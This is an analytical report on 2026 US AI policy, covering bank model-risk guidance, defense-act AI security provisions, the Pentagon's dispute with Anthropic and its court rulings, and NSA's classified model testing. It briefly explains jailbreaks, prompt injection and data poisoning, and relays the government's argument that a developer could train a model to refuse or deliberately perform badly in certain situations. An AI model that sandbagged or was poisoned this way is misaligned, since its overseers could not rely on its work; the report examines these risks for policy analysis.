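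The text that the Federal Reserve and the OCC published states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), refers more cautiously to "non-compliance with this guidance alone". The difference is small in practice because a footnote to the shared text keeps the agencies' power to act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies' 2021 rules also already barred criticism for non-compliance with guidance alone.

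A separate rule that the OCC and the FDIC issued in August 2026 may matter more. It defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and is meant to focus examiners on material financial risks and compliance with banking laws (OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks*, 2026). Examiners could previously object to a badly tested model before it had done much damage, but they may now have to explain how the model threatens the bank's finances or breaks a law. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

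The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is also in a footnote. The agencies' stated reason was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies kept other machine learning within the guidance and told banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything left out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell therefore advised that generative AI is not exempt from the general expectations for banks.

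It was never clear whether SR 11-7 covered chatbots, because they produce text and its 2011 definition of a model required a quantitative output. But if a bank had used a language model to give each loan application a risk score from 1 to 100, the score would have looked much like a quantitative estimate. SR 26-2 covers such a score if it comes from an ordinary statistical model but excludes it if it comes from a generative one, even though the applicant faces the same decision and the generative model may be harder to explain.

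### What banks use for generative AI now

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, which would collect comments but impose no requirements (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasted the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, with state attorneys general who wanted Congress to do the opposite.

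By June, without waiting for the request, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask where banks used AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked what data the systems could reach, who had authority to shut them down, and how the bank would cope if a vendor had a safety breach. They drew on the existing frameworks for model risk and vendors, according to the Reuters report in The Daily Record, *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. By October, three federal regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese models and could control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

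In September, state bank regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that states supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Most of the banks they supervise are small, so the playbook applies to many banks that SR 26-2 largely doesn't cover.

On November 4 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, written mainly for generative and agentic AI. The framework, which the OCC prepared with AI's help, has sixteen components, from permitted uses and human oversight to testing and internal audit. It advises examiners to consider what could happen if a system fails and how much autonomy the system has. In an example from OCC (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.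 SR 26-2 sorts systems partly by their technology and would cover neither of these.

Much of the OCC's November framework resembles SR 11-7. A bank may keep an inventory of its AI systems with an owner for each, have the systems tested independently, and monitor them after release. In the component on model risk management, the OCC says some of that field's principles "may be instructive" for AI, but banks may need to adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

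The OCC says that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A sensible compliance officer will probably read it anyway, because it indicates what examiners will look at.

Banks also have other texts to work from:

- The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties covers a vendor from its selection to the end of the contract. It applies to a company that supplies an AI model much as it does to one that processes payments.
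- In February 2026 the Treasury released an AI risk management framework for financial services. It adapts NIST's AI RMF and divides it into 230 control objectives, which makes it far more detailed than the original. A Treasury-backed group of officials and companies also produced a glossary, the AI Lexicon, for bank managers and examiners (Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*).
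- New York's Department of Financial Services sent a letter in October 2024 on AI and cybersecurity. It added no requirements, but explained how firms should apply the state's existing cybersecurity regulation to threats such as faked voices, and to the AI systems and vendors they use themselves.

NIST has benefited from the lack of an interagency text on generative AI. Without one, a bank that wants to cite a recognized document may well choose NIST's AI RMF, even though NIST has promised to revise it. Compliance Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Pre-Implementation Assessment*, a form for banks considering an AI system, cites the framework.

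### Did regulators give up the default?

From 2011 to April 2026, a single document governed banks' models. No such document now covers generative AI, which the agencies excluded from the successor guidance. They have not started the consultation they promised, and they attach disclaimers to what they do publish. The new guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. On this evidence, the regulators gave up the text that had served as the default.

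The practice has lasted better. Large banks still employ the validators they hired under SR 11-7, who already know how to keep an inventory and question a vendor. *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, an unofficial guide to governing Microsoft's Copilot assistant, suggests that firms tell examiners they still apply SR 11-7's principles to Copilot. One guide does not show what banks do, but its writer presumably expects examiners to accept that answer. Examiners have also been trained on AI, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2026).

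Some banks have another reason to continue. A Canadian bank with American branches must prepare for E-23 across its business, and an American bank may have a British subsidiary subject to SS1/23. It would be awkward for the American bank to validate a chatbot in London but use the same one in New York without validating it.

Two writers have argued that the federal exclusion is less of a retreat than it looks. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributed it to rapid change that makes definitive guidance impractical, and held that banks must still face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners have tools they can use now. Both arguments are plausible, and the questions examiners have been asking since June support them. But habit is a weaker foundation than published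 guidance, because validators are a yearly expense and a manager looking for savings can now point out that no interagency text calls for their work on generative AI. Small banks have even less reason to start a validation team. No published figures seem to show whether banks have cut these teams since April.

The old methods also fit the new systems imperfectly. The car-loan model gives one number for each applicant, and two years later the bank can check those numbers against who defaulted. An agent that handles customers' disputes may take thousands of different actions, so someone has to read a sample and decide which were right. The bank usually rents the underlying model from a developer that keeps its training data secret and may replace the model within months, before the bank's validators have finished checking it.

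The parts of SR 11-7 most likely to survive for generative AI are those that don't depend on understanding the model, such as the inventory, the named owner, the questions for vendors and the power to switch a system off. These require few resources, and examiners can check them. Independent validation is less likely to survive. A bank can still assign a team to validate a system and file the team's report, but for many uses of generative AI, banks and examiners have no agreed test that the system must pass.

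## Which AI contract terms do the Pentagon and other federal buyers impose?

A federal agency that buys an AI model can write its conditions into the contract. Security terms require the supplier to protect the system against theft and tampering. Use terms set out what the government may do with the system and whether the supplier can object. In a December 2025 law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write new security terms. The Pentagon wrote its main use term itself, and one supplier, the AI developer Anthropic, refused to accept it.

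### Security terms in the 2026 defense act

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, and to make contractors follow it.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of a database of AI laws, applies to any AI system the Pentagon acquires and to all the components involved in developing and deploying it. These include source code, training data, details of methods and algorithms, evaluation software, and *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief would want the weights most, because a foreign government with a copy of them and enough computers could run the model itself and train away its safeguards.

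The duties apply to any company whose agreement with the Pentagon involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting such technology. That includes a cloud company that only keeps model weights on its servers, but probably not a shipbuilder that uses a chatbot to draft its reports.

The framework must address several risks:

- insiders who misuse their access
- counterfeit parts and *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, for instance so that a model takes a missile truck for a bus
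- tampering with a system by an adversary
- theft or accidental exposure of a system or its data

It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The most capable systems take priority, and the strictest requirements should give them protection similar to what *national security systems* get, meaning the government's computers for work such as intelligence and weapons.

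These provisions concern people who might steal or corrupt a system. Section 1513 mostly doesn't cover an uncorrupted model that gives wrong answers or pursues a task by means its users never approved. Section 1533 comes closer to covering such failures by creating a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the framework as including performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

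The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* requires a department-wide security policy for the Pentagon's own use of AI. The policy must address attacks such as *jailbreaks*, which get a model past its safeguards, and *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material a model reads. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

Congress expected the Pentagon to base much of its AI contract terms on existing standards. Section 1512 calls for "industry-recognized frameworks", and section 1513 names NIST's Special Publication 800 series. The list in section 1513 isn't exclusive, so the Pentagon could also use NIST's newer SP 2400 drafts on AI.

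### How section 1513 reaches contractors

The Secretary must put the new practices into the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the DFARS, or take "other similar action". The framework must, as far as feasible, extend existing programs, including CMMC, which checks contractors' cybersecurity. The Secretary must also weigh the requirements' security benefits against how much they would slow AI development, and tailor them to each contractor's work, so a company that stores model weights need not follow rules meant for one that trains models.

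Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) suggested that these provisions might help create de facto standards beyond defense because the Pentagon buys so much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* makes a similar point about market incentives, though the group lobbied for the provision. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, also a law firm alert, predicted that the requirements would reach deep into the supply chain and lead to False Claims Act cases. It also said the Pentagon was unlikely to abandon CMMC. The Pentagon has since suspended the program's planned outside audits, so a new AI requirement would now depend mainly on contractors' own assessments.

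Section 1513 could still spread further than CMMC has, because model weights are harder to isolate than a machine shop's drawings. An AI developer may sell nearly the same weights to the Pentagon and to everyone else. If it guards only the military copy, a thief will take the commercial one. The developer therefore has a good reason to guard every copy, even though guarding only one would save some money. The same is true of training data and source code, which often exist before anyone makes a military version.

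But the Pentagon could read Section 1513 narrowly and protect only the copies of a model that it uses. It could also exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, as it did in its cybersecurity clause. The section contains no such exemption, but officials could cite its cost-benefit test to argue for adding one. Even a broad reading would mainly affect AI developers and their cloud hosts. A hospital that uses the same model would get a better-protected product without doing anything.

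Section 1532 of the act also bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Freshfields expected contractors, including distant subcontractors, to have to certify that they comply. Contractors could easily extend the ban to their other work, because blocking DeepSeek on every employee's computer is easier than checking who uses it for which customer, and a company loses little if an American model does the same job.

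### What the Pentagon has delivered

| Section | Requirement | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for the Pentagon's AI | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current AI security | August 31, 2026 |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | June 16, 2026 |
| 1513 | Security framework and contract rule | No date |
| 1533 | Assessment team | June 2026 |
| 1533 | Assessment framework | June 2027 |
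| 1533 | Assessment of major AI systems | 2028 |

AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists the section 1533 dates for the team and its framework. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* gives the date for major systems and says the team ends by 2030.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a section 1513 framework or proposed a contract clause by early December 2026. It is harder to tell whether it met the other deadlines, because the update and the report go to congressional committees, which don't have to release them. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* argued that the report could matter far beyond the Pentagon, partly because it must examine commercial tools for securing AI systems while they run. Other buyers can't copy from the report if it stays private.

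CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, is a discouraging precedent for the AI contract rule. Crowell & Moring trace the program to the 2020 defense act, but it entered contracts only in November 2025, almost six years later. At that pace, an AI clause would enter contracts in late 2031.

Congress may add to the list before then. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A House Armed Services subcommittee's proposals included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models quickly. These proposals are in tension, since a department that wants new models within weeks has less time to test them. Incident reporting has spread more readily in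 the past, as with the breach notification laws, but a program that only collects reports inside the Pentagon would give outsiders nothing to copy.

### "All lawful purposes"

The Pentagon's main contract term on AI use began as a negotiating demand. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

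In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

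An ordinary software license lets the seller forbid uses that the law allows. The new term removes that power. The Pentagon's lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and for classified work a court may never review their decision.

The term fits awkwardly with the Pentagon's own AI policies. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Governable* means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

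The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the Pentagon can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

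These documents are department policy, which a Secretary can revise without a vote in Congress. A use that breaks the directive might still be lawful, so a contract that says only "all lawful purposes" gives the supplier no right to insist that the department follow either document.

Hegseth's January memorandum had a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Three weeks earlier, Congress had taken the opposite approach by making compliance with ethical principles part of the section 1533 assessments. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, section 1061 of the same act gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis. Congress can use these provisions to question the Pentagon, but they don't add limits on use to suppliers' contracts.

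### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denied wanting autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who would define these uses.

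On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate AI. Suppose an agency lawfully buys phone location records and shopping histories. An analyst might need days to reconstruct one person's life from them, but a model could do it for millions of people. The agency could call this lawful analysis of purchased data, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was describing how its models behave, not second-guessing military expertise.

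The government argued that a private company should not hold a veto over military operations. Officers can't plan around software if its maker may dispute a use during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

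The government also argued that a vendor that distrusted the Pentagon could train a new version of its model to refuse or to perform badly in certain situations. The developer supplies each new version, and nobody can fully inspect how a model works. At a May 2026 hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

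Anthropic answered that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they use it. Testing cannot rule out bad behavior in situations that nobody tried, so the government's worry about new versions is reasonable, but it applies to every developer. By August, the government had conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, and it relied mainly on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

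On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to "all lawful uses". He threatened to declare the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that can exclude it from defense work. Alternatively, he would deem Claude essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

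### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes in early March. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
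| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Later status | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

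Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The department could still choose another vendor by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court supervision of military purchasing during an active conflict. In September, Judge Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution.

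The D.C. Circuit majority in the Anthropic case gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange, operate or control something skillfully. Under that reading, a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This account comes from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

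The rulings conflict less on the statutes than they first seem to, because a statute that covers "any person" who "manipulates" a product is much broader than one that covers an adversary who subverts it. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, since Lin treated the designation as retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Secretary's judgment about national security.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) expected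 the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. The government had separately appealed Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's brief (2026).

For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, while civilian agencies may use it. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The Justice Department had told the California court much the same about the section 3252 designation. It also said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

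Hegseth's February announcement had gone much further, banning all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this, but several law firms had advised defense contractors that they might want to reconsider their dealings with the company. Anthropic estimated that enforcing the government's measures would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The disputed agreement was worth at most $200 million. The Pentagon's leverage over an AI developer therefore depends heavily on whether it can threaten the developer's other sales, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves part of that threat in place.

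### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published allow "all lawful purposes" but prohibit using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and limited the Pentagon to models running in the cloud, which makes it harder to build a model into a weapon.

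OpenAI said its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change to Directive 3000.09 would not loosen the terms. If so, the contract gives OpenAI a protection that "all lawful purposes" alone does not. But the contract's limit on weapons follows Pentagon policy, which permits some autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted a limit based on its own judgment of what Claude could do safely. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater".

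Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work in February, and Google reportedly agreed to similar wording in April. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Competition among vendors probably did as much as the January memorandum to establish the term, because a developer that refuses it loses the business to a rival with a comparable model.

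### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, so its terms could extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies. On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, GSA published a draft AI clause. The clause would require a supplier to give the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also prohibit the system from refusing a request because of its developer's discretionary policies.

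Much of the draft had a basis in two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers AI purchasing in general. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, applies an executive order against "woke AI" to language models.

| Subject | OMB memoranda | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | No training of commercial AI on nonpublic data without the agency's consent | Similar ban, with detailed rules on handling data |
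| Origin | Preference for American AI | Requirement to use American AI |
| Neutrality | Models should be truthful and ideologically neutral | Similar requirement |
| Permitted uses | Agencies should obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy | License for any lawful government purpose |

The largest departure is in the last row. Under M-26-04, agencies are to get a copy of the vendor's acceptable use policy, while the GSA draft would have let the government override that policy. M-25-22 also exempts national security systems, so neither memorandum explains the Pentagon's demand.

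Industry groups objected that the draft departed from normal commercial terms and that GSA had allowed too little time for comment. GSA extended the comment deadline from March 20 to April 3. The groups also objected that the draft would have made resellers responsible for the compliance of the developers whose models they use. For example, a company that sells an agency a document-search tool may rent the underlying model from a large developer, and a small reseller has little power to change that developer's terms.

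GSA issued another version of the clause on June 17, so the March wording is no longer the latest. Agencies have to apply the memoranda whatever GSA's clause contains, so the terms on data and neutrality don't depend on the clause alone. Neither memorandum requires the license, so GSA could remove it and still comply with both.

The March draft is good evidence that the Pentagon's term had reached a civilian agency's plans within weeks. It is weaker evidence that the term spread from the Pentagon to GSA, because both answer to the same president, who had just attacked Anthropic for trying to impose its terms of service on the military. GSA may have copied the Pentagon's wording, or both agencies may have been following the White House. Either way, a new president could reverse the policy at both agencies at once.

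"All lawful purposes" is also unlikely to spread to private customers, because it gives one buyer wider permission, which a developer can easily grant in a separate contract. Anthropic already had different usage policies for the Pentagon and for commercial customers before the dispute began. A ban on refusals could require changes to the model itself, but developers can often make those for one customer too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow the agency's work, and private customers kept the ordinary version.

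## Can the intelligence agencies set a standard that is partly secret?

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special attention. NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computers. The tests it uses on AI models are classified, so its role is much harder for outsiders to examine than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where they can read much of the record.

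### What the order says

The order, as published in the Federal Register, assigns the main work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. NSA's director decides what counts as a *covered frontier model* after consulting CISA's director and two White House officials.

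Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the order, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered.
2. Officials run the classified tests, and NSA's director decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The agencies share their assessment "as appropriate", so they may keep some of it from the developer.
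3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company might be one, so that it can repair its own software before attackers get the model.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so ordinary customers could wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing, because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

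The order gives no agency the power to stop the final step, and under its terms nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance. But developers can choose only whether to give access. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote in a post on X that Breaking Defense quoted, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." NSA can test a model already on sale, whether or not its developer has joined the program.

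The threshold also determines only which models the government should look at, not how well a developer's safeguards must work before a model is released.

### What the civilian center lost

Until June, NIST's testing center was the main federal office with early access to commercial models, under its agreements with the large developers. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May about who should do the testing. The order largely settled the dispute over cyber tests in NSA's favor. The lead agencies must consult Commerce, acting through NIST, on the benchmarks and the framework, but NIST is not among the officials whom NSA's director must consult about which models are covered.

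The order did not cancel the center's agreements. It also did not change the center's work on chemical and biological risks, since the classified benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities.

The center's public reports may have been the larger loss, because a retailer choosing a model could read the center's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek but can't read NSA's assessments. A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of June 26, before other members of Congress took up the question in August. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, he wrote that the center's published work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported a role for NSA but wanted the center to keep working beside it and publishing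 where possible.

On the day of the order, OpenAI called for the civilian center to conduct mandatory tests of the most powerful models, and for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but would not describe it. The order classifies the benchmarks but has no provision for classifying the framework. The official said the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

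Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Outsiders know about the contents mostly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters anonymously.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and fewer employees would have access. Officials from several agencies would take part. They asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

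The framework leaves out *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. On the day officials told developers this, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promoted American open-source AI at a security conference (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). The exclusion helps American companies that release open models, but it also exempts Chinese open models that worry US officials. It is also odd on security grounds, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so testing before release ought to matter more for open models than for closed ones.

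The order may also fail to cover models that a developer keeps for its own use, because it counts its 30 days back from a planned release, and a developer may run a model internally for months without planning one. The America First Policy Institute has argued that developers should have to disclose any sufficiently capable system, whatever its stage of development. The concern is practical because an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

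| Item | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Published | Anyone |
| Cyber benchmarks and threshold | Classified | Agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |
| Framework for developers | Unclassified but withheld | Companies that the White House briefed |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Unpublished | Unclear |
| List of covered models | Unpublished, if one exists | Unclear |

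### Complaints and a lawsuit

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a review whose terms they had never seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers also worried that customters might come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

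Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only tech companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give the job to a civilian agency, argued that such an agency could be seen and questioned.

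On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmarks. The group also wants records on GOLD EAGLE, which the order created as a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse in July without naming any participating company.

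In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the court to make the agencies hurry. It argued that it could not wait for ordinary processing because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release might go through the hidden review.

CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners. Neither seems to have appeared by early December.

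It isn't clear how much testing takes place under the framework. In August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", but he did not name any company that had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean several things, including using a commercial service. Kosiba's remarks did not show that the voluntary program was fully running.

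### Intelligence rules that outsiders can read

The intelligence agencies have also had public rules on AI. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House published an accompanying framework for AI in national security systems. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. It listed other uses as *high-impact*, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Agencies could use AI for these purposes if they assessed the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions and trained its operators before using it, and monitored it afterward.

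On June 5, 2026, three days after the NSA order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The 2024 framework depended on the earlier memorandum, so it has lost its authority too, although an agency could keep some of its practices voluntarily.

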